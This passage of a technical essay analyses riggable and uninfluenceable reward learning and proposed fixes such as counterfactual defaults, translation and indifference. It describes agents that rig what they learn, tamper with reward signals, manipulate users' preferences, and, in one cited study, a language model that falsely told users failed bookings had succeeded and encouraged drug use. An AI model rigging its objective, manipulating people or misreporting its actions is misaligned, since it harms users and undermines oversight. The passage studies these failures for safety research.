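This is a full list of scores, one for every history, and not just a score for h. The value of a policy π scores each history by the average that the same history produced:

value of π = sum over h of P(h | π) × [sum over R of P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)]

This formula has the same form as the one for a fixed mixture, except that the probabilities are no longer constant. They depend on the history h, which depends on the policy. The agent can therefore raise its value either by doing well on the candidates or by producing histories after which ρ favours a candidate that is easy to do well on.

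The bracket gives one number per complete history, so it is an ordinary reward function. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this function alone doesn't show whether the learning process behind it is sound. For example, the forum bot behaves exactly like a bot designed to hand out passwords. They therefore put their conditions on the learning process rather than on the agent's behaviour.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable

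Conservation of expected evidence is the principle that you can't expect to become more confident of something. If you are sure that tomorrow's news will raise your probability of rain, you should raise it today. Armstrong's post applies this to a coin that has landed but that the agent hasn't seen. The right reward function is RH if the coin shows heads and RT if it shows tails. An agent that looks will become certain of one or the other, with equal chances, while an agent that doesn't look will stay at one half each. The expected average reward function is 0.5RH + 0.5RT in both cases. But if the agent can turn the coin over, it can make the expected average whichever function it prefers.

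A learning process is unriggable if, for every history h′ that the agent may have reached, the sum

sum over h of P(h | h′, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, where h runs over the complete histories that continue h′. Otherwise the process is riggable. The probabilities in the sum include the agent's prior, its initial distribution over possible environments, so the same rule can be riggable for one prior and unriggable for another.

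Uninfluenceability is a stronger condition. Suppose that each possible environment μ has its own distribution over reward functions, P(R | μ), and that nothing the agent does can alter it. The agent can't see which environment it is in, but its history makes some environments more probable than others. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some choice of P(R | μ) satisfies

P(R | h, ρ) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

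for every reward function and every complete history. Learning the reward function is then nothing more than learning about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect its probabilities for the environments to move in any particular direction, whatever policy it follows.

### A child asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so after any history the banker reward function RB gives 10 and the doctor reward function RD gives 1. In what follows, only the child's prior about the parents' answers changes, while its learning rule stays fixed.

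| Child's prior | Expected average after asking the mother | Expected average after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, banker or doctor equally likely | 0.5RB + 0.5RD | 0.5RB + 0.5RD | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent answers independently, banker or doctor equally likely | 0.5RB + 0.5RD | 0.5RB + 0.5RD | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | RB | RD | riggable |

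When the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the environment, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. But if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, it chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1.

When the answers are independent, the expected averages are equal, but no fact about the parents settles which career is right. Suppose the environment is one in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, RB becomes certain while this environment is still possible, so RB must have probability 1 in it. If the child asks the father, RD must have probability 1 in it by the same reasoning. Both can't hold, so the process is influenceable.

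The choice of parent matters in that environment, and it has the opposite effect in the environment where the two opinions are swapped. The effects cancel because the child thinks the two environments equally likely. Ryan Carey suggested a statistical parallel in a comment on Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. An unriggable process is like a treatment with no effect on average, while an uninfluenceable one is like a treatment with no effect on any individual patient. Armstrong's earlier post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* makes the similar point that being uninfluenceable amounts to being unriggable given all the background facts about the world. If the child with independent parents learned in advance what each would say, and they disagreed, its process would become riggable.

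Some riggable processes look sensible. Suppose the AI in the cake example can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. One rule is to investigate until it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, then ask that guard and accept the answer. Suppose the AI is 98% sure that the red guard is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide. Its best policy is then to avoid becoming any surer, or to force the red guard to say "death" first. Asking a guard at random and accepting the answer is a cruder rule, but it satisfies the formal conditions.

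### An unriggable process that rewards losing

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black. When it plays white, its reward function is RW, which gives 1 if white wins, and when it plays black, its reward function is RB* = 1 − RW. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours.

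Because the coin is fair, the swap leaves the expected average at 0.5RW + 0.5RB*, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps is rewarded when its opponent wins. If the two players are evenly matched and we ignore draws, playing to win gives an expected reward of 0.5, while swapping and then playing to lose can give nearly 1.

The test averages the reward functions over the two results of the toss. The swap changes which colour the agent is playing when each function comes up, but not how often each comes up, so the average stays the same and the process passes. The process is influenceable, because heads can lead to either reward function depending on the agent's action. Even so, uninfluenceability is less of a safeguard here than it seems, because Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same averages, and so the same best policy, as an uninfluenceable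 one on a large enough set of environments.

### Giving up reward for certain

Riggable processes have a worse fault, which appears in the earlier example if both reward functions give 1 point less for asking the mother. In that example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under RB | 9 | 10 |
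| Score under RD | 0 | 1 |
| Reward function the child ends up with | RB | RD |
| Value to the child | 9 | 1 |

The child asks the mother, although both candidate reward functions score asking the father higher. Armstrong and colleagues describe such a policy as sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that there is another policy whose every possible outcome scores higher, on every candidate, than any possible outcome of this one.

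Without the 1-point penalty, the child's process was just as riggable, but the child lost no reward by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this depended on the particular reward functions. For every riggable process, some affine relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate with another reward function and leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is affine if the replacement for a weighted average of two candidates is the same weighted average of their replacements.

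The proof constructs the relabelling by finding a point at which two actions lead to different expected averages, then choosing new reward functions that all score one of these actions exactly 1 point below the other. For the child, the new RB can give 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the new RD can give −1 and 0. Asking the mother leads to RB and earns 1, while asking the father leads to RD and earns 0. The child therefore asks the mother, even though both functions score asking the father 1 point higher.

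Armstrong's *Reward function learning* gives a milder example of the fault. A robot can cook pizzas or clean up mud, and it can push a lever that determines which of the two counts toward its reward. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas, go to the lever, set it to cooking and stop. The trip to the lever produces nothing and serves only to make the earlier cooking count.

Armstrong and colleagues also state a converse, that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Their argument is roughly as follows. Suppose policy A is certain to beat policy B on every candidate, and for each candidate pick a threshold between B's best score and A's worst. If the choice of policy doesn't change each candidate's expected probability, the expected threshold is the same under A and B. A's expected score is above that threshold and B's is below it, so B can't be the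 best policy.

This works for the child's two candidates. But unriggability as defined fixes only the expected average, and when some candidates are affine combinations of others, the same average can come from different probabilities. Consider an agent that chooses between actions a and b and then sees a fair coin land:

| History | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Reward function learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
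| a, heads | 6 | 16 | 11 | 11 | R1 |
| a, tails | 16 | 6 | 11 | 11 | R2 |
| b, heads | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | R3 |
| b, tails | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | R4 |

In every row R1 + R2 equals R3 + R4, so both actions have the same expected average and the process is unriggable. Action a is worth 6 and action b is worth 10, so the agent chooses b, even though every candidate scores both outcomes of a above both outcomes of b. The guarantee needs a further condition, such as affinely independent candidates. Designers with a long list of overlapping candidates should check the expected probabilities directly.

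### The counterfactual fix

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and they illustrate the idea with an agent told to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the function that somebody put there an hour ago, it can't influence the instruction. If it must maximise the function that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. If it must maximise the function that somebody would have put there had they never switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope, but that won't help it learn what would otherwise have been there.

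To apply this to a learning process ρ, designers choose a default policy π0 and define, for each environment,

P(R | μ) = sum over h of P(h | π0, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side is what ρ would have output if the agent had followed the default policy in that environment. It doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable. If the child's default policy is to ask the mother, the right career is the one she would have named. The father's opinion is then useful only as evidence of hers, so it is useless if the parents answer independently.

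*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same construction on a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent walks past the user, who corrects it. The agent can also step on tiles that flip the sign of either reward. An ordinary agent makes both rewards positive and collects everything. An agent whose default policy is to walk to the user and stay there can predict the correction, so it collects diamonds.

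Everitt and colleagues note that an agent built this way may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. It also still has a reason to gather information, and might do so by undesirable means, such as interrogating the user by force. They compare this agent with one that judges every plan by its current reward function and plans as if that function would never change. The second agent has no reason to resist or seek a correction, but it can't prepare for one. They suggest applying the second design to the learning process itself, so that people can replace a learning process that turns out badly.

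The choice of default policy also matters a lot. Armstrong has proposed using the policy of an agent that only learns and doesn't try to maximise anything, but he admits that such an agent is hard to define.

### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example on a 4-by-3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting square, the mother is two squares east, money is one square north, and a stethoscope is one square south. Entering the money square gives a reward of 10 under RB, entering the stethoscope square gives 1 under RD, and every turn gives -0.1 under both. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward function is the average 0.5RB + 0.5RD. The first parent it visits determines which reward function it learns.

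The researchers trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state by trial and error, and repeated every set-up 1,000 times. The standard agent used the learning process unchanged. The counterfactual agent used the default policy of walking to the mother, so its correct reward function is the one she would name. The table gives the scores on that reward function.

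| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor (riggable) | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor (riggable) | takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent (unriggable, influenceable) | asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same (uninfluenceable) | asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

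In the first row, both agents know what the mother will say. The standard agent walks to her anyway, because its learning process makes RB certain only if her answer is part of the history. The detour takes four extra turns, which lower the agent's reward under both candidate reward functions, so this is a case of sacrificing reward with certainty.

When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent doesn't ask. It values going straight to the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, because it still gives RB a weight of 0.5. Asking would leave it with RD, under which it could earn at most 0.7.

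When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects a reward of 5.2, which it gets if the parents agree. If they disagree, it pursues the wrong career and gets −0.3, so its actual average is 2.45.

This last gap arises partly because the researchers stipulated that the mother is right. Had they chosen the father, the standard agent would have done as well as any other. The results in the two riggable rows don't depend on this choice, because going straight to the money beats going by way of the mother under either reward function, and when both parents say doctor it doesn't matter which one is right. The grid is tiny, and each agent starts with the correct probabilities for the parents' answers, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't show how often larger systems would behave this way.

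### Uninfluenceable processes with bad objectives

Armstrong warned in *Reward function learning* that an uninfluenceable process can still be a bad one. "Find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is as uninfluenceable as "find out what the adult wants and do it". Asking an infant who answers at random is also uninfluenceable if the infant's answers are already fixed as facts about the environment, and so is a process that never learns anything.

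Koen Holtman, whose *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes safety mechanisms for future AI systems, raised a related objection in a comment on Armstrong's companion post. Suppose the only candidate is a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and the process gives it probability 1 after every history. The process is unriggable because the agent can't change its reward function, but the agent still has a strong incentive to make the teacher smile by any means, including drugs. Holtman concluded that this mathematical approach probably won't work unless further conditions separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

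Holtman is right that the word "uninfluenceable" suggests a stronger guarantee than the definition gives. The definition prevents an agent from influencing which reward function counts, but that function can still reward manipulation. "Dead end" is too strong, though, because an agent with a good list of candidates can still do harm by influencing which one it learns, as the child and the chess player do. Everitt and colleagues treat the two problems separately, as tampering with the reward function and tampering with the information it receives, such as a smile that no longer indicates a happy teacher. They look for a different remedy for each.

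Holtman also worried that if people's feedback does depend on an agent's actions, an agent whose prior excludes this has a false picture of the world and may act unsafely or wastefully. He tried to construct a clear example but did not find one.

In another exchange, in Armstrong's *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Rohin Shah defended cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a reward function that only the human knows. He argued that this set-up contains a true reward function by construction. Armstrong replied that the difficulty remains in the assumptions connecting what people do with what they prefer. This seems right as far as it goes, since a robot with a bad model of people can update flawlessly and still learn the wrong reward function.

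A process that learns from human feedback may never be fully uninfluenceable. Armstrong observes that when an AI asks people about their preferences, the AI learns something, but the people also learn about themselves and form new preferences. He sees no clear line between manipulating people and helping them work out what they want. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. Armstrong suggests accepting a little rigging in exchange for other benefits, and working on how to measure and limit it.

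### Agents that shift the feedback they learn from

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models people whose reward functions change, partly because of the AI. In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob's original reward function scores this at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at 100. If the AI maximises Bob's total reward, scoring each step by the reward function he has at the time, exposing him for three steps yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. It therefore converts him over three steps or any longer period.

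Using Bob's initial reward function throughout removes that incentive. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep feeding him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind and find that each either leads to undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many situations.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would rate it highly for that. It did so even when only 2% of users were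 vulnerable, and it behaved normally with the rest.

Two attempts to prevent this partly failed. Mixing in safety training hardly reduced the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Most of these cases resemble Holtman's smiles more than the child's choice of parent. The simulated users rated replies by a fixed rule, and the model learned which replies scored well. Advice on risky choices came closer to rigging, because the model learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful action, which made users more likely to take it. Users who took it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers call that set-up unrealistic.

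Developers do train on ratings from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 1 million examples from the Meta AI chatbot, labelled by whether the user had given the reply a "love" reaction. The model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users seldom give refusals that reaction. This bias in the signal is not evidence of manipulation, but agents exploited the same kind of weakness in the simulated experiments.

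*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tested direct tampering. Its agents learned a grid puzzle with an extra reward signal that an automated search had found. The agent solved the puzzle in all 20 runs. When the researchers added a free action that reset the signal, the agent succeeded in only 4 of 20 runs. Late in training, the agents with this action typically used it 46 to 48 times per episode. They learned less than agents trained on the puzzle's own reward alone, although that comparison used different random seeds.

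One proposed remedy is to shorten the agent's planning horizon. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to choose each step for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of that step. The paper proves that, unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, such an agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards. This would remove the reason to convert Bob at a loss now for a gain later. It would not have helped in the single-reply therapy conversations, because the agent can still gain from influencing the approval it gets for the current step.

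Another remedy is to limit how far the AI may shift people's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for systems that adapt to each user, but warns that they could gradually shift users towards preferences that suit somebody else's commercial or political aims. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring such shifts by comparing the preferences a person would be expected to have under the AI's policy with those expected under a baseline policy. It caps both the shift in any single step and the total over time.

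The baseline plays a similar role to the default policy in the counterfactual construction, and someone has to choose it. Minimal intervention might be reasonable for a shopping assistant. For teaching, where one aim may be to change what a pupil cares about, *Constructive Alignment* suggests using a human tutor as the baseline.

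## Correcting a learning process by adding reward functions

The counterfactual fix discards most of a riggable learning process. The agent predicts what it would have learned under a default policy and pays no attention to the rest. Armstrong describes a lighter repair in his 2020 post. The designers keep the process, work out how far each policy pulls the average reward function away from the average under the default policy, and add the difference back:

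corrected mixture for π = mixture for π − average for π + average for the default policy

Every policy then has the same expected average, as an unriggable process requires. The first term is a probability distribution and the other two are reward functions, so Armstrong asks how one can add to or subtract from a probability distribution. He answers that riggability depends only on averages, which use probabilities as weights. Any of the many mixtures with the right average therefore works.

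In his example, the policy leads to R1 or R2 with probability 1/2 each, and the default policy leads to R1 − R2 with probability 3/4 and R2 with probability 1/4. The default average is 0.75R1 − 0.5R2 and the policy's own average is 0.5R1 + 0.5R2, so the correction is 0.25R1 − R2. Adding the same reward function to every candidate in a mixture is a translation, and it moves the average by exactly that function. Here are the translated mixture and two others with the same average, with the household robot's scores for scrubbing, the elaborate dinner and the simple dinner:

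| Corrected mixture | Probability | Candidate | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate both candidates | 1/2 | 1.25R1 − R2 | (12.5, −10, 1.5) |
| | 1/2 | 0.25R1 | (2.5, 0, 1.5) |
| Certainty | 1 | 0.75R1 − 0.5R2 | (7.5, −5, 1.5) |
| Copy the default mixture | 3/4 | R1 − R2 | (10, −10, 0) |
| | 1/4 | R2 | (0, 10, 6) |

All three mixtures average to (7.5, −5, 1.5), and a robot that will learn nothing more scrubs. If the robot can still learn, the first row has the strange result that a robot told "food matters" scrubs the kitchen, because the candidate that used to be R2 is now 0.25R1. With the third mixture it would cook, but the designers would first have to decide which of the household's answers, each with probability 1/2, indicates a candidate with probability 3/4.

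### Correcting one step at a time

A single correction at the start is not enough, because an agent can rig the process halfway through a run. In an appendix to the "Pitfalls" paper, Armstrong and colleagues apply the correction at every step. They first choose a default policy and compute the average reward function that the agent should expect at the start if it follows that policy. This average is the anchor. Then, for each history h and each action a that the agent might take next, they define

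T(h, a) = (corrected average at h) − sum over o of P(o | h, a) × (original average after h, a, o)

where o is the next observation and both averages assume that the agent follows the default policy from then on. T(h, a) is the amount by which action a would shift the expected average, with its sign reversed. They add it to every candidate in every history that continues with a, and then move on to the next step. Since the corrected average at each step already includes the earlier corrections, each new T replaces the last one instead of piling on top of it.

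Suppose that by default, if the robot leaves the household alone, the household will say "cleanliness" or "food" with equal probability, so the anchor is 0.5R1 + 0.5R2. If the robot first persuades the household to say "cleanliness", the original average becomes R1, T becomes 0.5R2 − 0.5R1, and the corrected average is still 0.5R1 + 0.5R2. If the robot then persuades it to switch to "food", the original average becomes R2, T becomes 0.5R1 − 0.5R2, and the corrected average is again unchanged. The robot gains nothing from either conversation, loses the chance to find out what the household wanted, and makes the simple dinner.

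Translation would repair both riggable cases in the gridworld experiment. When the mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and the default is to ask the mother, every history gets RB, so the agent can go straight to the money. When both parents say "doctor", the agent can no longer keep RB by refusing to ask. When the parents' answers are independent, the process is already unriggable and translation changes nothing, so the agent still asks the father because he is nearer, which the counterfactual fix would have prevented.

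An unriggable process also makes training easier. A robot that can push a lever to choose between cooking and cleaning doesn't know what a pizza was worth until the run ends, so ordinary Q-learning, which credits each step as it happens, gets the value wrong. Armstrong shows in *Reward function learning the learning process* that under an unriggable process the agent can score each step by its current average of the reward functions instead. Suppose a pizza is worth 1 under the cooking function and 0 under the cleaning one, and the two are equally likely. A robot that cooks the pizza before asking its owner counts it as 0.5. The pizza later turns out to be worth 1 or 0, but its expected value is still 0.5, and only the expected value matters for choosing a policy.

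### The counterexample

Armstrong and colleagues also show where translation goes wrong, with the smallest example that can do it. The agent takes one action and then sees a fair coin land. Action a makes the reward function R whatever the coin shows. After action a′ the coin decides between R and R′. The default is a, so the anchor is R. Action a′ has an average of 0.5R + 0.5R′, and its correction is therefore

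T(a′) = R − (0.5R + 0.5R′) = 0.5R − 0.5R′

| What happens | Original reward function | Corrected reward function |
|---|---|---|
| a, either side | R | R |
| a′, coin picks R | R | 1.5R − 0.5R′ |
| a′, coin picks R′ | R′ | 0.5R + 0.5R′ |

The average after a′ is now R, as required. But the second row rewards the agent for doing badly according to R′, which neither original candidate did.

In the household, let R be cleanliness and R′ food, and let a be getting on with the evening and a′ asking. A robot that asks and hears "food" ends up with (5, 5, 6) and makes the simple dinner, so it never cooks the elaborate one, whatever the household says. A robot that hears "cleanliness" ends up with (15, −5, 6) and scrubs, which looks fine until it has more options. Suppose it could also throw the groceries and the cooker into the garden and then clean what remains, for a score of 7 under R1 and −20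 under R2. Plain scrubbing scores higher under both, at 10 and 0. But the corrected function gives the new option 10.5 + 10 = 20.5 and scrubbing 15, so the robot throws out the groceries and the cooker.

Unriggability was supposed to rule out this fault, a choice that is certain to score worse on every candidate. The guarantee still holds for the corrected candidates, with the caveat about overlapping candidates from the last section, but it does not cover the candidates that the designers wrote down.

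### No correction that learns can stay inside

The convex hull of a set of candidates is the set of all their convex combinations, and the affine hull is the set of all their affine combinations. Armstrong and colleagues prove that translated candidates always lie in the affine hull, because the weights in T add up to zero. Their counterexample shows that translated candidates can lie outside the convex hull.

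In the counterexample, no correction can keep the average after a′ at R, use only reward functions on the segment between R and R′, and still let the agent learn from the coin. Each corrected reward function would have the form (1 − w)R + wR′ with w between 0 and 1, so their average would be (1 − W)R + WR′, where W is the average of the w's. For this to equal R, W must be 0. Since no w is negative, every w must then be 0, so every corrected reward function is R.

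The argument extends to any number of candidates, provided that the default average is one candidate, R, that is not a convex combination of the others. If the corrected functions put a total weight s > 0 on the other candidates, then R = (1 − s)R + sQ, where Q is some convex combination of those others. Subtracting (1 − s)R and dividing by s gives R = Q, which the condition excludes. So an agent whose correction stays in the convex hull never learns. The condition is needed because if R3 = 0.5R1 + 0.5R2 is a candidate and is also the default average, an agent can move from R3 to R1 or R2 without leaving the segment between them.

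The problem comes from using a default policy that learns nothing. If the default is a′ instead, the anchor is 0.5R + 0.5R′. Action a′ then needs no correction, and action a, which used to force R, leads to 0.5R + 0.5R′. All the resulting rewards stay on the segment, and the agent can learn everything there is to learn. The inactive default leads to the thrown-out cooker here, even though an inactive policy seems a natural choice because it looks safe.

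### How Armstrong chose among the corrections

Armstrong writes that he was trying to deal with this multiplicity in an old post about translations. Two of his posts from 2017 show his approach. In the first, *Translation "counterfactual"*, the objective depends on a button. In the household example, the robot's objective is R1 if somebody presses the button and R2 if nobody does, and each has probability 1/2. The robot then does something that raises the probability of a press to 3/4. Armstrong's correction leaves the robot's forecast of a press at 3/4 but makes the objective depend less on the button. With probability 1/2, somebody presses the button and the robot pursues R1. With probability 1/4, somebody presses it and the robot pursues R2, and with probability 1/4, nobody presses it and the robot pursues R2. Each objective therefore keeps its original probability of 1/2.

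*The best value indifference method so far* deals with the "subtleties concerning probabilities versus weights" that the post mentions but does not explain. Armstrong sets three conditions. The agent must not gain from rigging if it will learn nothing more, it must not gain from rigging if it is about to learn everything, and the correction should otherwise change the original process as little as possible. The first condition fixes the average. The second keeps the corrected values between 0 and 1, so they remain probabilities.

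His rule adjusts the probabilities instead of the candidates. It subtracts the shift that an action causes in the expected probabilities from the probabilities that the agent would hold after each possible observation. If the results all lie between 0 and 1, they are the corrected probabilities. Otherwise, the rule uses the valid probabilities that have the right average and are closest to these results in squared distance, weighting each observation by its probability. There is always exactly one such choice.

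For the button, the reversed shift is −1/4 for R1 and +1/4 for R2. After a press, the probabilities would be 3/4 and 1/4. After no press, they would be −1/4 and 5/4, so the second part of the rule applies.

| Rule | Pressed (probability 3/4) | Not pressed (probability 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | R1 | R2 |
| Plain translation | 0.75R1 + 0.25R2 | 1.25R2 − 0.25R1 |
| Closest valid probabilities | R1 with probability 2/3, R2 with 1/3 | R2 |
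| Never learn | 0.5R1 + 0.5R2 | 0.5R1 + 0.5R2 |

The third row shows the correction from the earlier post, where R1 follows a press with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. In the table, 2/3 and 1/3 are the robot's beliefs after it sees the press. The hull still limits the closest valid probabilities. If the default average is a single candidate, as in the counterexample, the robot never learns under these probabilities.

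Armstrong also offers a simpler alternative, which drops the second condition and always uses plain translation. Some weights then come out negative, but they still add up to a reward function that an agent can maximise. The drawback is that the agent may have a reason to keep changing its objective. Suppose a card names the robot's objective and the robot can redraw it by tossing a fair coin as often as it likes. The default is to leave the card alone. Under plain translation, the weight on R1 starts at 1/2, rises by 1/2 whenever the coin lands on cleanliness and falls by 1/2 whenever it lands on food. Three draws for cleanliness give 2R1 − R2. More extreme functions have higher best scores, so the robot's expected score rises from 10 after one draw to 10.5 after two and 12.5 after three. With valid probabilities, the first draw settles the objective and redrawing gains nothing.

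So the second condition seems to be worth having, even though it sometimes leaves the agent unable to learn.

Armstrong notes that, even under his rule, the agent may end up with an objective that nobody asked for, as when somebody presses the button for cleanliness and the robot gives food a weight of 1/3. He expects this to discourage rigging, because an agent usually gets more reward when the people around it agree with what it is doing. He adds that if the agent later manipulates people into agreeing with its objective, it is in expectation only undoing its earlier manipulation. This is true on average, but the people will still have been manipulated twice.

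### Indifference, compound rewards and compensation

The button comes from work on making agents indifferent to events that change their objectives. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguish three goals. The first is a reward that depends on an event without giving the agent a reason to change the event's probability. The second is "effective disbelief", in which the agent behaves as if some event could never happen. The third is a seamless transition from one reward function to another.

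The first goal leads to compound rewards, which score a run by one function if an event happens and by another if it doesn't, such as "R1 if somebody presses the button, R2 otherwise." An agent that can influence whether the button is pressed will do so whenever one of the two functions is easier to satisfy. There are several ways to remove that incentive.

The evidential method treats the probabilities of the event as fixed at their original values, whatever the agent does, so the agent maximises half its expected R1 given a press plus half its expected R2 given no press. Armstrong objects that the agent could arrange for somebody to press the button only if it wins a lottery, with a chance of one in a million, and would then score the R1 half of its objective as if it had won. Under his correction, the agent pursues R1 alone in the one case in a million where it wins and an almost even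 mix of R1 and R2 otherwise, so the lottery does not inflate its expected reward.

The causal method ties the compound reward to an event the agent can't influence, such as a radioactive decay that very occasionally forces the button down or holds it up. The agent receives a constant reward in all other runs, so only the ratio between the two rare events matters, and the agent can't change it. But because the agent cares only about runs in which the decay happens, it acts as if no human ever genuinely presses the button, which is an unintended form of effective disbelief. Armstrong points out that a person who presses the button and finds that it doesn't move is likely to resist, and that the agent may then manipulate the person to avoid the loss.

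Designers can instead make the transition seamless by compensating the agent when it switches objectives, with a bonus equal to the reward it expects to lose by switching. Suppose the child's mother will say "banker", for a value of 10, and its father will say "doctor", for a value of 1. A bonus of 9 for being told "doctor" makes asking either parent worth 10, so the child has no reason to prefer one over the other. If it asks its father, it becomes a doctor and does the job properly, because the constant bonus doesn't change which policy is best from then on.

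If we instead use translation with the mother as default, asking the father leads to RD + (RB − RD) = RB, so the child hears "doctor" and goes into banking. Translation changes what the agent pursues, whereas compensation changes only its reward for switching. The compensated process is still riggable by the definition, since the expected average is RB after asking the mother and RD + 9 after asking the father. Compensation removes only the incentive to rig, and only as long as the bonus is accurate. If the child could actually get a reward of 12 as a banker, it would go back to asking the mother. Translation needs only the default policy and the probabilities of the observations, not an estimate of how well the agent will do.

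### An uninfluenceable counterpart

Translation, like any other correction of averages, doesn't stop an agent from influencing what it learns in ways that balance out. *Rigged reward learning* gives the example of a domestic robot whose owner will return in an hour and is equally likely to tell it to tidy or to cook. If the robot sets its own switch at random now, with equal odds, it gains an hour of work. This leaves the average unchanged, so a correction of averages doesn't prevent it.

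This makes it more surprising that every unriggable process can be paired with an uninfluenceable one. The full theorem is that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process and another set of possible environments with its own prior, such that every observation keeps the same probability and every complete history keeps the same average reward function. The new set can always be the set of all deterministic environments, in which the agent's actions fully determine what it sees.

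In the example of the child with independent parents, the original learning process is influenceable. The construction replaces it with one that assigns a single reward function to each of the four equally likely environments. Each reward function starts as the overall average, 0.5RB + 0.5RD. For every question the child could ask, the construction then adds the amount by which the answer in that environment would change the average. This amount is 0.5RB − 0.5RD if the answer is "banker" and 0.5RD − 0.5RB if it is "doctor".

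| Mother would say | Father would say | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| banker | banker | 1.5RB − 0.5RD |
| banker | doctor | 0.5RB + 0.5RD |
| doctor | banker | 0.5RB + 0.5RD |
| doctor | doctor | 1.5RD − 0.5RB |

If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the first and second environments are equally likely, and the average of their reward functions is RB, as before. The construction includes answers to questions the child never asks, so the weights grow with the number of advisers. If ten independent relatives would all say "banker", the function for that environment is 5.5RB − 4.5RD.

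Armstrong and colleagues point out that the solution is not unique. They offer a second one that gives 2RB where both parents say "banker", 2RD where both say "doctor", and zero where they disagree. More generally, the averages stay the same if any reward function S is given to both environments where the parents disagree, 2RB − S to the one where both say "banker", and 2RD − S to the one where both say "doctor". If S rewarded juggling, for example, the child would still become a banker on hearing "banker", but its objective in the environment where both parents say "banker" would include a penalty for juggling.

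The four environments are not always enough. In a variant of the example, the parents write down their answers and the child chooses a parent, then sees both answers but obeys only the parent it chose. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father "doctor", the child knows which environment it is in, but the career depends on its choice, so no function of the environment alone can determine its career. The theorem still holds because the construction adds twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments has probability 1/16, and the effects of the impossible ones cancel out, so what the child sees has the same probabilities as before.

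The theorem gives an even odder result for the chess player who can swap its reward functions before the coin toss. The player's possible environments are "heads whatever it does" and "tails whatever it does". The construction adds two in which the swap changes the coin. The averages require both possible environments to receive the same reward function, which the construction sets to 0.5RW + 0.5RB*. This function equals 1/2 no matter who wins, so the corrected player cares about the result only because of the two added environments, which can't occur. Since its averages match the original player's, it also swaps its reward functions and plays to lose.

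### What equal averages leave out

Two learning processes with the same average after every complete history have the same best policies. They are also both riggable or both unriggable, because the definition of riggability refers only to averages. The last two examples show that they can still differ in whether they are uninfluenceable, which candidates they use, and what an environment's reward function means. For example, 1.5RB − 0.5RD can't be read as the parents' wishes. RB doesn't penalize a banker for volunteering at a clinic on Saturdays, but the corrected function does, even though neither parent objected to medicine.

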